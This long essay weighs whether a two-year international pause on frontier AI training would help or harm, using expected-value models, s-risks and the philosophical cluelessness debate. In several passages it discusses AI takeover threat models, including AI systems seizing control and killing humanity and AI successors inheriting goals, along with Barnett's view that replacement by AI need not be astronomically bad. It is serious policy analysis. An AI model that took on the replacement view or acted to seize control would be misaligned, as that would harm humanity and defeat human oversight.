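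Matt Clancy, the economist who put a trillion-dollar value on a little extra growth, used to think it obvious that better science was good for the world. He told the *80,000 Hours Podcast* that taking this for granted had come to seem a mistake. In an example from the interview, reformers find a way to pick better research projects, and science moves 10 percent faster. After ten years, it is a year ahead. If a cheap genetic engineering method that anyone could use with parts bought online would have appeared in year ten, it now appears in year nine, and the world is exposed for an extra year to whatever people do with it.

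In *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk*, Clancy (2023) models this trade by weighing gains in health and income against the expected damage from new biological capabilities. The returns to science are strongly positive if he leaves out the possibility that those capabilities end civilization. If he includes it, whether the returns are positive depends on how much the long-run future counts and on whose forecasts one believes, and the forecasters he draws on disagree widely about extinction. The model covers biotechnology, so its numbers do not carry over to AI. But it shows that an economist can count all the ordinary benefits generously and still need a probability of catastrophe to judge whether faster progress is better.

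### Why a pause might backfire, and what has changed since 2023

In 2023 an open letter called for a six-month halt to training models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best. Critics replied that a halt would make AI more dangerous. Their most interesting objection was that it would hinder alignment research, the work of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend. Engineers learn by building something, watching it fail and correcting it. A pause would confine researchers to models that already behaved fairly well, leaving them few new failures to learn from. Critics pointed to the years before 2020, when researchers had nothing resembling a general AI to study and produced much theory that later proved of little use.

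Amodei agrees with the critics about 2023. He writes that studying models then to learn about dangerous AI would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He also accepts their premise that safety research needs capable models, but he reaches a different conclusion because today's models are capable enough to be worth studying. The 2023 argument is therefore weaker now, but it still has some force because during a full pause, researchers could study the models of late 2026 in great detail but couldn't check whether their methods work on the next generation. Amodei's proposal avoids this problem by letting training continue more slowly.

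Barnett makes a broader version of the argument from learning. Aircraft, elevators and anesthesia became safe, he says, because people used them widely, found out what went wrong and fixed it. A pause on training would interrupt less of this than he suggests, since millions of people would go on using existing models and finding their faults. The analogy also holds only for failures that leave people able to fix the cause. Investigators can study the wreckage of a plane crash and help prevent the next one, but nobody could apply the lesson if an AI system took control of the world.

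Stockpiled computing power is another concern. If chips keep improving while nobody may train larger models, AI ability could jump suddenly when the pause ends, and society would be less ready for that than for steady progress. Critics noted in 2023 that the computing power a dollar buys had been doubling about every two and a half years. On that trend, a company could buy about 1.7 times as much for the same money after a two-year pause. If better algorithms also doubled what each chip could do, the jump would be about three and a half times. That would be manageable if the pause ended in stages, but more alarming if every company started its biggest training run at once. A treaty that also limited chip production would shrink the jump but cost more.

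The third worry in 2023 was that a pause would let less careful developers take the lead. Critics expected important countries to refuse to join and researchers to move abroad or go underground. The pause in the example is international, which removes part of the objection, but cheating is still a concern. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, sees some hope of preventing it, because frontier AI needs large numbers of chips from a very specific supply chain. Algorithms are much harder to police, and as they improve, any computing power outside the agreement becomes more useful. A treaty might therefore work well in its first year but poorly by its fifth, which favors a short pause.

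Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, argues that safety work takes time, and that humanity will die if it lacks the time to make each new generation of AI safe before building it. In his view, anyone who admits that this could happen but rejects any significant restraint has in effect decided to die if it does. He thinks a wiser civilization would hold back a good deal, and he strongly favors at least building the ability to do so. But he also thinks that real-world efforts at restraint could do net harm by concentrating power, giving ground to authoritarian governments, or provoking a backlash without making anyone safer. It is easier for countries to agree to stop than to agree on when to proceed. A body that approved new models might have to share valuable algorithms among its members.

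Two years may also be too short. Eli Lifland (2026), writing for the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that making the risk very small would take many years. He doubts that researchers are a year or two away from knowing how to align superintelligence, AI far more capable than any person. He still wants a pause on AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and would use it to negotiate a longer international slowdown. If talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing the race. On this view, a two-year pause would help mainly by leading to an agreement, and would do little to reduce the risk if it simply expired.

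The timing of a pause also matters. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers only the interests of existing people and finds that, under many assumptions, the best course is to move quickly to the threshold of superintelligence and then pause briefly before full deployment. The blogger Scott Alexander (2026), in *Against SURA*, prefers a global pause lasting decades, but his fallback if that is impossible is similar. He thinks companies that care about alignment should coordinate, keep their lead for as long as they can, and use it at the last moment for safety research, when they have AI systems on the brink of superintelligence to work with. "SURA" is his name for the policy he opposes, in which a company stops alone and raises awareness, with no plan in case its rivals race on.

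The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, objects that Alexander has picked a weak version of a unilateral pause. In Irving's version, a company stops training, moves its staff to alignment and product work, and starts training again if nobody follows. This would at least limit the harm of losing ground to careless rivals. People who want to stop early argue against waiting for the last moment because nobody knows when that moment is and governments need time to get a pause working. They also expect that one pause would make another easier. But a second pause could be harder if the public remembered the first as a costly false alarm.

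So a Δ of one percentage point may be the net result of several larger effects that partly cancel. Suppose two years of research and negotiation raised the odds by two points, while stockpiled chips and cheating lowered them by one. If the chips and cheating did twice as much harm as expected, the pause would leave the odds unchanged, and if they did three times as much, it would lower the odds by a point. Some of this can be tested. Researchers can check whether safety methods developed on one model still work on its successor, and governments can find out how large a hidden training run their inspectors would miss. We would learn more about the pause from either result than from another estimate of the number of habitable planets.

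### A pause that never ends

An accelerationist who expects humanity to spread among the stars might regard a pause itself as the existential catastrophe if it meant that superintelligence was never built. *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump we'll ever have* (wolajacy, 2026), a pseudonymous post on LessWrong, a discussion forum popular with AI safety researchers, argues that never developing superintelligence would be worse than even a moderate existential risk. It attributes AI progress to the long-run fall in the price of computing and to an enormous rise in investment, which depends on debt, momentum and market sentiment. On this view, a pause would scare off investors and probably bring on an "AI winter", a period in which funding dries up. Progress would then depend only on the falling price of computing, which is the slower of the two forces.

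A small chance that a pause becomes permanent would be enough to make it harmful rather than helpful in expectation. Suppose that a pause that ends on time raises the chance of a good future from 0.80 to 0.81, and that a pause that never ends counts as a bad outcome. If q is the chance that the pause never ends, the overall chance of a good future is 0.81 × (1 − q), which falls below 0.80 once q passes about 1.2 percent.

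However, the post gives better reasons to expect a long interruption than a permanent one. Funding for AI collapsed in the 1970s and again around the end of the 1980s, but recovered both times. If the price of computing keeps falling, each decade makes a restart cheaper. A 20-year winter would be very bad for people who needed the medicines, but out of a future lasting a billion years, the delay itself would lose only 20 billionths of V. The winter would seriously damage the long-run future only if another catastrophe struck in the meantime, or if the world that resumed the work was less able to handle it.

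The AI researcher Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks a pause is unlikely to last for an extremely long time. She compares people who worry about this to a person on fire who refuses to be put out for fear of never being warm again. She argues that people will not forget about AI if it is as valuable as its supporters say, and she sees no reason to think that present society is so much more capable than future ones that it must decide now. This is a persuasive reason to doubt that a pause would last forever, since a permanent worldwide ban would need every government to keep refusing an enormous advantage, but it is a weaker reason to doubt that one would last decades.

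Past moratoriums have sometimes been lifted and sometimes led to permanent bans. Biologists who stopped some recombinant DNA experiments in 1974 soon resumed them under safety rules, and the US government lifted its 2014 pause on funding certain dangerous virus research after three years. But after the Fukushima disaster in 2011, Germany announced a three-month moratorium on plans to keep its older nuclear plants running, then decided within months to close all its nuclear plants. Other countries kept building reactors, so this example does not show how a ban could last worldwide. A lasting worldwide ban might require a world authority with sweeping surveillance powers, and that authority could itself be an existential risk.

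A treaty that expires after two years unless governments vote to renew it is far less likely to become permanent than one that lasts until developers prove their systems safe, because no one yet knows what would count as proof. PauseAI's demand is closer to the second kind. A pause advocate can reduce q considerably by accepting an expiry date, but development could then resume before the research is finished.

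The choice of V also matters here. The low estimate of 10¹⁶ lives requires no new technology, so a world that never built superintelligence could in principle still have that future. Losing AI forever is an astronomical loss only if V is close to the larger estimate, 10²², which is a million times higher. An accelerationist using the low estimate has to argue that humanity would destroy itself without superintelligence, and that argument again depends on state risk.

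### If AI replaces humanity

Barnett's replacement objection compares extinction by AI with extinction by asteroid. If an asteroid destroyed all complex life on Earth, the universe might stay empty, and everything in V would be lost. AI systems that wiped out humanity would survive. They would probably build their own civilization and might spread to other stars. Barnett considers this a terrible disaster for the eight billion people it would kill, but not an astronomical one, since intelligent life from Earth would still have its vast future. In his view, people who say that the future would be lost are often valuing the human species as a category, which an impartial utilitarian has no reason to do.

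To judge the objection, let r be the value of an AI civilization as a fraction of V, so that B, the worth of a bad future, is rV. Preventing takeover is then worth (1 − r)V, and the change in the odds is worth Δ(1 − r)V. With V at 10¹⁶, one percentage point is worth 50 trillion lives if r is one half. If r is 0.999, it is worth 100 billion, still about 800 times the present loss. The far future would drop out of the decision only if r were above about 0.999999. If r were greater than 1, preventing takeover would make the long-run future worse, a conclusion some of e/acc's founders might accept.

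One reply is that AI systems may not be conscious. They could run a brilliant civilization in which nobody felt anything, and then r would be zero. Barnett thinks this reply wrongly treats the material a mind is made of as what makes it matter. Many philosophers would agree with him that a mind made of silicon could in principle be conscious, but the particular systems that took over might not be. If there were a 50 percent chance that they were conscious, and conscious AI minds were as valuable as ours, r would average one half.

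Other critics accept that AI systems could be conscious but doubt that they would care about the right things. People can expect their descendants to share much of their outlook, because parents and culture pass it on. An AI that had seized control might fill the universe with something that neither it nor anyone else enjoyed. Barnett answers that future AI will also inherit from us, through its training data, and that human generations replace one another too. This is a fair point about AI in general, but it is weaker for AI that kills everyone, because training would have failed to pass on one of the most widely shared human values.

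He also says that an AI civilization could be far better or far worse than ours, and that we should suspend judgment for lack of evidence. But suspending judgment leaves r unknown rather than equal to 1, so it cannot support the claim that replacement would not reduce the value of the long-run future.

He also asks for a reason to think that a pause would have lasting effects, which is harder to provide. If AI will eventually run the world anyway, a two-year pause might only delay the handover, preventing just two years' worth of loss. The pause advocate has to claim that AI systems built after the pause would have better aims and that those aims would persist. This is plausible if the first systems to gain great power can copy their goals into their successors, since good goals, like bad ones, would then last. If values drift over thousands of years regardless of where they start, the benefit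 fades. Research on whether AI systems keep their goals when they train other systems would be relevant, as would progress in telling whether AI systems have experiences.

### Doubts about the future itself

So far V has been positive by definition, because it is the value of a future that goes well. Survival doesn't guarantee such a future, though people often treat the two as the same. Some longtermists worry about suffering risks, or s-risks, in which a vast future contains suffering on a scale that has never existed. Humanity could settle thousands of worlds and fill them with misery, perhaps by bringing animal farming along or by using huge numbers of simulated minds as laborers without considering what they felt. Powerful AI systems in conflict might also use torture as a threat.

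Factory farming is the best evidence that this could happen without anyone intending it. People now kill more than 80 billion land animals for food every year, many after short lives in severe confinement. Almost nobody wants the animals to suffer, but they do because raising them this way is cheap and technology has made it possible on such a scale. *A longtermist case for advancing technological progress* starts its argument from the past benefits of progress, but concedes in a footnote that, if animals matter morally, factory farming could make the record of technology extremely bad.

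The case that the long-run future has positive expected value is that many people and other agents want happiness, for themselves and often for others, while very few want suffering for its own sake. A civilization with enormous resources could pursue happiness directly and remove much of the suffering that now comes as a by-product, for example by growing meat without animals once that became cheap. Survivors can also change course when they discover a moral error, whereas extinction is final. But suffering caused as a by-product can outweigh the benefits people sought, and those who benefit may not care to check for it. Someone who gives suffering much more weight than happiness may reject the optimistic case even if good lives far outnumber bad ones.

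Suppose, for illustration, that seven in eight of the futures in which humanity survives are worth V each, and the rest are worth −kV each. Survival is then good on average only if k is below 7. If k is 10, a pause that only made survival more likely would lower the expected value of the future. Rushing to settle the stars would also be a mistake in that case, because the expansion that accelerationists want to hasten would be bad on average.

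A pause might not affect all these futures equally. If it left the odds of survival unchanged but moved one percentage point of probability from a horror worth −V to a good future, the gain would be equivalent to 200 trillion lives, twice the gain from preventing extinction with the same probability. People who fear astronomical suffering have reason to ask whether a two-year pause would lead societies to adopt better laws and take more care in how they treat minds unlike their own. The historical evidence is mixed. People abolished legal slavery almost everywhere over the last two centuries, but they also developed factory farming in the second of those centuries.

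## Deciding when the direction cannot be established

Someone who has weighed the research time, the stockpiled chips and the risk of a permanent ban may still be unable to tell whether a two-year pause would raise or lower the chance of a good future. Governments will have to decide anyway, and leaving things as they are is also a decision. How someone in this position should choose depends partly on the kind of ignorance they face.

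### Whether the unknown effects cancel

Someone who leaves home a minute late slightly alters the traffic, which changes who meets whom and eventually which children are born. One of those children might start a war, but leaving late is no more likely to lead to a war than leaving on time. The unknown effects therefore plausibly cancel, and the person can decide based on whether she will miss her train. The philosopher Hilary Greaves called this simple cluelessness in a 2016 paper. In complex cluelessness, there are real reasons to think one option's unforeseen effects would tend to be better, real reasons to think they would tend to be worse, and no clear way to weigh these reasons.

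In *Should you go with your best guess?*, Anthony DiGiovanni (2025) recounts the philosopher Andreas Mogensen's example of a donor choosing between the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes bednets, and the Make-A-Wish Foundation, which grants wishes to sick children. Bednets save lives, and they may also make the population grow faster. That could speed up innovation, strain natural resources, reduce the number of wild animals and change the risk of extinction. Each of these effects has a known mechanism, but they do not all count in favor of the same charity.

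A pause would have effects of both kinds. It would change which engineers meet and marry, which someone evaluating the pause can ignore. But extra research time and a stockpile of chips would each shift the odds in a known direction, by an amount nobody can measure well. In this respect, a pause is much more like the bednets than the late departure.

When nobody knows which way a pause would shift the odds, assuming that its effects on them cancel favors not pausing. That assumption sets Δ at exactly zero, and the pause then loses by about 126 million lives because the delay loss and the present cost remain. DiGiovanni (2026) adds in *Cluelessness* that such a balance could not hold once new information arrived. A person who learns of one more way for a pause to backfire should also revise her view of the ways she hasn't thought of yet, and she has no reason to expect the effects to cancel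 exactly after that revision.

### Acting on a best guess

The most familiar response is to estimate Δ as well as possible and act on the result. Of two careful analysts, an optimist about the pause might put Δ at +0.02 and a skeptic might put it at −0.01 (these figures, like the earlier ones, are illustrative). A judge who trusts them equally averages their estimates and gets +0.005. That is worth 50 trillion lives when V is 10¹⁶, so she supports the pause.

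If she gives the optimist a weight of w, the average is 0.02w − 0.01(1 − w), or 0.03w − 0.01, which is zero when w is one third. At a weight of 34 percent the pause gains two trillion expected lives, and at 33 percent it loses one trillion. It is hard to imagine evidence that would justify one of these weights over the other.

The tipping point is one third however large V is. In most decisions, when the big considerations nearly balance, smaller ones that people understand better can settle the matter. When V is large, they can do so only if the balance is extremely close. Here the deaths of 124 million people could tip the decision only if the optimist's weight exceeded one third by less than half a millionth.

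There are serious arguments for having a best guess anyway. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp*, argues that perfectly rational people always have precise probabilities, because someone without them might turn down a pair of bets that together guarantee a profit. DiGiovanni answers a related argument by rejecting one of its assumptions, roughly that a choice should depend only on what can still happen, not on what the person has already refused. The dispute is technical, and a government is unlikely to make the exact mistake of turning down two such bets.

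The track record of forecasters matters more in practice. Good forecasters make precise predictions about wars and elections that are clearly better than chance, which suggests that careful guesses about murky questions contain some information. DiGiovanni replies that nobody has checked a forecast about civilization after superintelligence, and that judgments about the far future can depend on differences in probability too small for any forecaster to detect. But parts of Δ concern treaties, chip markets and research over the next few years, where the forecasters' record is relevant. A best guess about whether countries would cheat on a treaty therefore deserves more trust than one about how cheating would affect the next billion years.

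Taking the midpoint of a range of probabilities doesn't remove the arbitrariness, because there is usually more than one way to do it. Suppose a pause helps only if researchers use the time well and the treaty holds, that these are independent, and that each has a probability between 0.5 and 0.9. The chance of both is then between 0.25 and 0.81, with a midpoint of 0.53. But multiplying the midpoints of the two original ranges gives 0.7 × 0.7, or 0.49. If the possible gain and loss are the same size, a pause is worthwhile only when the chance of both is above 0.5, so it is justified under the first method but not the second.

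An estimate that a pause would gain 50 trillion expected lives therefore mostly reflects the weight used to calculate it. Publishing the weight at which the answer changes would be more useful, because readers could then judge whether their own weight is higher or lower.

### Suspending judgment

DiGiovanni, who has written the most detailed case for suspending judgment, thinks people sometimes have no best guess worth acting on. In his example, someone wants to know whether working toward a pause would reduce existential risk or backfire. After long thought, she finds that the evidence favors neither answer, but the two don't seem equally well supported either. If forced to answer, she would say "reduce", but the choice would feel arbitrary.

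He suggests describing such a person's belief with a set of probabilities. *A note against the maximality rule* (JohannWolfgang, 2026) gives the range in this example as 0.45 to 0.65. The range means that her evidence gives her no reason to prefer any number in it to the others, which makes it different from a margin of error around a number that more thought might uncover. DiGiovanni admits that the ends of the range are somewhat arbitrary too, and he is not confident that beliefs about a pause should be indeterminate in a way that affects decisions.

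One sign of such a belief is that a little more evidence does not change the verdict. Nearly 34,000 people signed the 2023 open letter for a six-month pause. If the number rose to 40,000, a person who gave the signatories' opinion some weight would have slightly more reason to favor a pause. That would break the tie if she had thought the two sides exactly equal, but she would still be undecided if she had no idea how to compare them.

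DiGiovanni's larger argument concerns unawareness. People have never thought of many of the outcomes that matter, and they grasp many others only vaguely. The phrase "AI takes over" covers an enormous number of possible histories, some far better than others. DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, proposes to evaluate an option in four steps:

1. List the broad outcomes that people can think of, and add a catch-all for everything else.
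2. Describe more specific versions of each outcome.
3. Give each version a value, and allow every reasonable way of dividing the probability among them.
4. Calculate the option's expected value under each of these divisions.

The result is a set of expected values. One option is better than another only if its expected value is higher under every reasonable estimate. If it is higher under some estimates and lower under others, the two options are incomparable, not equal. Philosophers use the term "maximality" for the version of this rule that applies to ordinary imprecise probabilities.

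For the optimist and the skeptic, the set runs from a gain of about 200 trillion lives to a loss of about 100 trillion, so the rule does not settle whether to pause. Agreeing on the odds would not be enough to settle it. Suppose everyone accepted that a pause would move one percentage point of probability from an AI takeover to a good human future, worth V. A takeover might lead to a universe in which nobody feels anything, worth zero, or to a civilization of thriving AI minds, worth 2V. If the universe without feeling gets a weight of 0.8, a takeover is worth 0.4V on average and the pause gains 60 trillion lives, but if it gets a weight of 0.2, a takeover is worth 1.6V and the pause loses 60 trillion.

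The catch-all is harder still. People tend to notice possibilities that interest them, that their friends discuss, or that make their plans look worthwhile. The considerations found so far may therefore be a biased sample, and nobody knows which way it is biased. DiGiovanni concludes that impartial concern for all consequences gives us no reason to prefer any action to any other.

Greaves and the philosopher William MacAskill rejected this kind of worry in a 2021 paper defending a strong form of longtermism. In a passage that DiGiovanni quotes, they write that no plausible degree of imprecision would undermine their case. They think that, on every estimate in any reasonable set, efforts to reduce AI risk save more than 0.001 lives per $100. DiGiovanni answers that they badly underestimate how often such efforts could backfire.

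The equivalent claim about the pause would be that every reasonable estimate of Δ is positive. That might be defensible for a small safety research grant, but it is much less believable for a halt to a whole industry, which several people who take the danger from AI very seriously expect to do harm in some of its likely forms. So even if Greaves and MacAskill are right about reducing AI risk in general, that does not justify the same confidence about a pause.

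This result removes the astronomical benefit of speed as well as that of a pause, and the rule gives no special standing to inaction. The decision then depends on other considerations. DiGiovanni mentions duties to address atrocities already happening and moral limits on what people may do in pursuit of good results, and in his 2026 summary he adds honesty and compassion. Someone could suspend judgment about the next billion years and still have firm views on whether companies may expose the public to a serious risk without its consent.

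People are unaware of many consequences of everything they do, but DiGiovanni argues that this rarely matters for ordinary goals, so the argument does not undermine every decision. On any reasonable estimate, a person who wants to avoid injury should use the sidewalk instead of wandering blindly into the road. Unawareness becomes a problem when the goal is the total welfare of everyone who will ever live. Buhler (2026), in *The Train to Arbitraryland*, tests where the problem begins by taking a button that would certainly cause a catastrophe and adding realistic complications one at a time. We can do the same for a pause. A halt just before the launch of a system that everyone knew to be deadly would be easy to justify. The case gets harder as we add doubts about the date, other countries, and what happens when the halt ends, in turn, and it is not obvious at which point the justification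 disappears.

*A case for ignoring unawareness* (Crisford, 2026) considers the more practical reply that if DiGiovanni is right, nobody has a good reason to choose anything, so people may as well act as if he were wrong. This works if nothing else is at stake, but a judge who would otherwise decide for the sake of the sick, or of people who never agreed to the risk, would be letting an arbitrary guess about the far future outweigh those people's interests.

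### Comparing worst cases

Other rules give an answer even when the estimates disagree. In *Unsharp sharpness*, Sahlin and Weirich defend maximizing the minimum expected utility. For each option, the judge finds the lowest expected value that any reasonable estimate gives it, then picks the option whose lowest value is highest. A related rule is to pick the option with the smaller maximum regret, which is the most that an option could fall short of the alternative.

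The table applies these rules, as well as a plain average and DiGiovanni's rule, to three versions of the disagreement. The small effects of delay and present cost do not change any verdict.

| Estimated chance of a good future | Equal-weight average | Better under every estimate | Best worst case | Smallest maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 without a pause; 0.82 or 0.79 with one | Pause | No verdict | No pause | Pause |
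| 0.80 without a pause; 0.82 or 0.77 with one | No pause | No verdict | No pause | No pause |
| Either 0.50 without and 0.52 with, or 0.80 without and 0.79 with | Pause | No verdict | Pause | Pause |

When everybody agrees that the odds without a pause are 0.80, the worst-case rule opposes the pause only because the pause is the only thing in dispute. Such agreement is unrealistic. If the optimist about the pause is also the more pessimistic of the two about AI and puts the odds without a pause at 0.50, the worst cases are 0.52 with a pause and 0.50 without one, so the rule favors pausing. In effect, whoever is most pessimistic about the future as a whole makes the decision. If that person also thought a pause would backfire, the rule would oppose it, however many others disagreed.

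The regret rule depends on the extremes in a different way. Pausing could cost one percentage point and not pausing could cost two, so the rule favors pausing. If the skeptic revises −0.01 to −0.03, the rule favors not pausing. Adding analysts with estimates between the extremes would not change the result. Both rules are easy to apply once someone has decided which estimates are reasonable, but people in the debate about a pause usually disagree about that.

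### Ruling out half-measures

In August 2026, critics challenged DiGiovanni's argument in an essay competition connected with the EA Forum's *Cluelessness Critiques Week* (2026). The competition drew 76 essays, according to Aldred and Tremlett's *Results* (2026). The judges were Mogensen, DiGiovanni himself and Jesse Clifton, who has written on the subject with DiGiovanni. They gave a first prize of $2,500 and two second prizes of $1,500, but withheld a further prize of up to $50,000 because the essays had not significantly changed their minds. Their decision to withhold it is weak evidence for the argument, since DiGiovanni was on the panel, and the judges' specific objections are more informative.

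The philosopher Elliott Thornley won first prize. In *Challenging the unawareness argument with third actions and mixed actions*, Thornley (2026) imagines a claim so obscure that reasonable estimates of its probability run from below 1 percent to above 99 percent. You can take a gamble that saves 100 lives if the claim is true, take a gamble that saves 100 lives if it is false, or save one life for certain. DiGiovanni's rule does not rank either gamble above saving the one life, because each gamble saves less than one life in expectation on some estimate. But saving the one life is not the best choice on any estimate. Tossing a fair coin to choose between the gambles saves 50 lives in expectation, whatever the claim's probability. This is better than saving one life on every estimate, so some actions are better than others even by DiGiovanni's rule.

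More generally, Thornley says that people should avoid an action if no reasonable estimate makes it the best option, and that they may choose it if at least one makes it better than every alternative.

This applies to a compromise such as a six-month pause. Suppose the optimist thinks six months is too short for much research and would raise the odds by only 0.2 percentage points, while the skeptic thinks that stopping and restarting does much of the damage and that the six-month pause would lower them by 0.4. Neither the full pause nor no pause beats the compromise on both estimates. But a lottery with a one-in-four chance of the full two-year pause does, since it would raise the odds by 0.5 points on the optimist's estimate and lower them by only 0.25 on the skeptic's.

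Thornley uses the lottery only to show that the compromise is a mistake on these numbers, not to recommend drawing lots. Politicians might well find the compromise the most attractive option. A full pause and no pause are each best on one of the estimates, so his rule allows either. To choose between them, he would first check for moral objections that do not depend on consequences. He would then use his best guess, which now has less authority than before, and pick the option that does best on the probabilities he would give if forced to name some.

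Clifton called the argument "really neat" but thought that being best under one estimate gives an action very little support. In his example, continuing to work for a relatively responsible AI company might be the best action on one reasonable estimate and terrible on another, which would favor leaving and campaigning for a pause. He doubted that such a weak recommendation should override other moral views. He also found it odd to prefer a lottery to an option when you will no longer prefer the lottery's outcome to that option, whatever the outcome is.

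It is also hard in practice to identify actions that are never best. Thornley proposed asking whether reflection could favor an action over its close variants, such as giving $5 to a charity instead of $4.99 or $5.01. He conceded that this test does not work after a commenter pointed out a gap in the reasoning. In the example of the compromise, the numbers made it possible to check whether an action was ever best, but real governments would not have those numbers.

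### Degrees of justification

In *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification*, Magnus Vinding (2026) objects that DiGiovanni's rule lets the most extreme estimate alone prevent one option from counting as better than another. Suppose you can act to help people who face lifelong torture, and the expected effect of acting ranges from adding a nanosecond of torture to preventing all of it. Under the rule, acting is not better than doing nothing. If slight new evidence then ruled out the added nanosecond, acting would suddenly become strictly better. Vinding thinks that reasons should not work like this, and that one option can be better than another to a degree.

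He offers a simple index, only as an illustration. For an option whose expected value, compared with doing nothing, ranges from negative to positive, the index is the midpoint of the range divided by half its width. A score of 1 means the option is better throughout the range, and −1 means it is worse throughout. For the optimist and the skeptic, the range runs from −100 trillion to +200 trillion lives. The midpoint is 50 trillion and half the width is 150 trillion, so the pause scores one third. If the skeptic's figure changes to −0.03, the pause scores −0.2.

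Vinding's objection to the veto is strong, but the pause is not much like his torture case. In the torture case the dissenting estimate is trivially small beside the others, whereas with the pause the skeptic's loss is half as large as the optimist's gain. On this index the pause gets modest support, which depends on how extreme the most extreme reasonable estimates are.

The judges had other worries. Mogensen noted that DiGiovanni's rule answers a yes-or-no question, whether one option is better than another, and was unsure what a partial answer would mean. DiGiovanni suspects that the ends of the range are so vague that nobody can tell whether the midpoint is above or below zero. Clifton pointed out that a rule based on midpoints can give a different result when the same background is added to both options. A milder version of this problem appears in the pause case. Vinding's second formula,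 which compares two uncertain options directly, also gives one third when both analysts put the odds without a pause at 0.80. If the optimist puts them at 0.50 instead, the score falls to about 0.02, although neither analyst has changed his mind about what a pause would do. Vinding replies that such effects might be acceptable, and that rival rules have worse ones.

### Setting aside the effects nobody can judge

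The other second prize went to a writer using the name "Impartial Partially", for an essay defending bracketing. Bracketing means basing a decision on the consequences one is not clueless about and setting the rest aside. In the "bottom-up" version that the essay defends, the decision-maker considers whether an option would be better or worse for each individual, leaves out everyone for whom she cannot tell, and adds up the remaining verdicts. According to Aldred and Tremlett, the author's main argument is that altruistic reasons come from particular people. If one person has a clear complaint against an option and nobody has a clear complaint against the alternative, it is hard to see why the good of some larger total, made up of people we know nothing about, should override that complaint.

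Applied to a pause, this version gives a great deal of weight to a woman whose illness might kill her before a delayed drug arrives, because she clearly loses. A healthy 20-year-old might live to see either a catastrophe or a cure for aging. If nobody knows which way a pause moves the odds, this version doesn't count her interest in those outcomes, or the interests of nearly all future people. Some people would have a clear complaint against not pausing, such as a translator who would keep her job for two more years if nobody trained a better model. The decision then depends on fairly predictable gains and losses over the next few years, and if AI would bring cures quickly, it probably goes against the pause.

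Many people will find that hard to accept. The young woman may care more about surviving the arrival of superintelligence than about anything else, yet the rule leaves her out of the count only because the question is difficult. It is also hard to decide who counts as an individual. Mogensen observed that we can invent a name for whoever would occupy a certain position if we chose one option, and the other option is then bound to be worse for the bearer of that name. A pause would change who is born, so this method could create complaints against both pausing and not pausing.

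DiGiovanni was more favorable to this essay and said it moved him somewhat toward the bottom-up version. But he thinks moments in a person's life may be a better unit than whole persons, and he doubts that the most defensible kinds of bracketing would give much guidance. Donating bednets seems good for some people in the far future and bad for others, so even the verdicts left after bracketing may not give a clear answer when combined.

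### Keeping the option to pause

Every rule has problems, so a natural response is to postpone the choice. Governments could pay for research on what a pause would do, and prepare to impose one later by registering large stocks of chips, training inspectors and drafting a treaty. Carlsmith and the signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* want this ability to impose a pause later.

The value of information can be very large. If the judge trusts the optimist and the skeptic equally, pausing at once is worth 50 trillion expected lives. If a year of research could show for certain which of them was right, governments would pause only if the optimist was right. The research would then be worth half of 200 trillion, or 100 trillion expected lives. At the tipping point, where the optimist's weight is one third, pausing at once is worth nothing and the research is worth about 67 trillion.

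But AI development continues during the year of research, so waiting means choosing not to pause for now. If waiting halves what a pause can achieve, then with equal weights the advantage of knowing more disappears. An accelerationist might say that continuing development leaves open the option to pause later, and a pause advocate might say that a pause with an expiry date leaves open the option to build AI later. Both have a point, but the accelerationist has to explain why development would not lead to a takeover that rules out a pause, and the pause advocate has to explain why a pause would not become a permanent ban.

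Vinding thinks that doing research and building up flexible resources, such as money and capable people, are among the best-supported strategies under deep uncertainty. A new discovery is less likely to undermine the case for making discoveries and being ready to respond to them than the case for a plan that depends on one particular story about the future, which it can easily reverse.

DiGiovanni is not convinced, because research might settle the questions that are easy to study and leave the sign of Δ dependent on the others. People who read the findings might also campaign for a worse kind of pause, or their campaign might antagonize employees of AI companies who would otherwise have supported safety work.

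Surprisingly, his rule can also give no reason to study a question further before acting. Suppose that without further study governments will impose the two-year pause, with its +0.02 or −0.01, and that after further study they will choose a modest safety measure that raises the odds by 0.001 on both estimates. The modest measure is better than doing nothing on both estimates, but it is not better than the pause on the optimist's estimate, so the rule gives no reason to do the study. DiGiovanni describes this pattern in general terms, but he calls it an oversimplified picture and allows that some other principle might justify thinking more. The pattern will look to many readers like a reason to doubt the rule.

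DiGiovanni's rule does not recommend preparing to pause either, because the preparations are harmful under one reasonable estimate. If Δ is −0.01, and having inspectors and a treaty ready makes a pause ten percentage points more likely, the preparations reduce the expected number of lives by ten trillion.

Under a best guess, the ability to pause can be well worth having even when the case for pausing now is exactly balanced. At that tipping point, if governments with the ability would pause 60 percent of the time when a pause would help and 30 percent of the time when it would do harm, the ability is worth about 20 trillion lives. If they were equally likely to pause in either case, it would be worth nothing. So the argument for keeping the option open relies on a prediction that governments would respond in time to evidence about whether a pause would help. On the schedule that Amodei feared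 in September 2026, a year of research could use up the whole period in which a pause would help.

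## Checking whether a huge number and a tiny probability carry the argument

Someone who can't show that a pause would probably help may rely on the size of V instead. Suppose a pause advocate says only that there is a 10⁻¹⁵ chance (one in a quadrillion) that a pause would save a future of 10³⁵ lives. That is worth 10²⁰ lives in expectation. An accelerationist answers that there is a 10⁻²⁰ chance that the pause would prevent 10⁵² simulated minds from existing, an expected loss of 10³² lives. Neither has offered any evidence. The accelerationist's scenario is 100,000 times less likely, yet the expected loss is a trillion times larger than the advocate's expected gain. This is only because the accelerationist chose a bigger number of lives, and the advocate can respond by choosing an even bigger one.

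Calculations like this appear in serious philosophy. Christian Tarsney's *Exceeding Expectations* (2019) quotes a passage from Bostrom's 2013 paper that gives the figure of 10⁵² lives a 1 percent chance of being right. Bostrom concludes that lowering existential risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point would do more good than saving 10²⁰ people. His figures multiply out to 10³⁰ lives, ten billion times more than he says. The error makes no difference to his argument, which is a little worrying because an error that large would matter in most subjects.

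### Pascal's wager and Pascal's mugging

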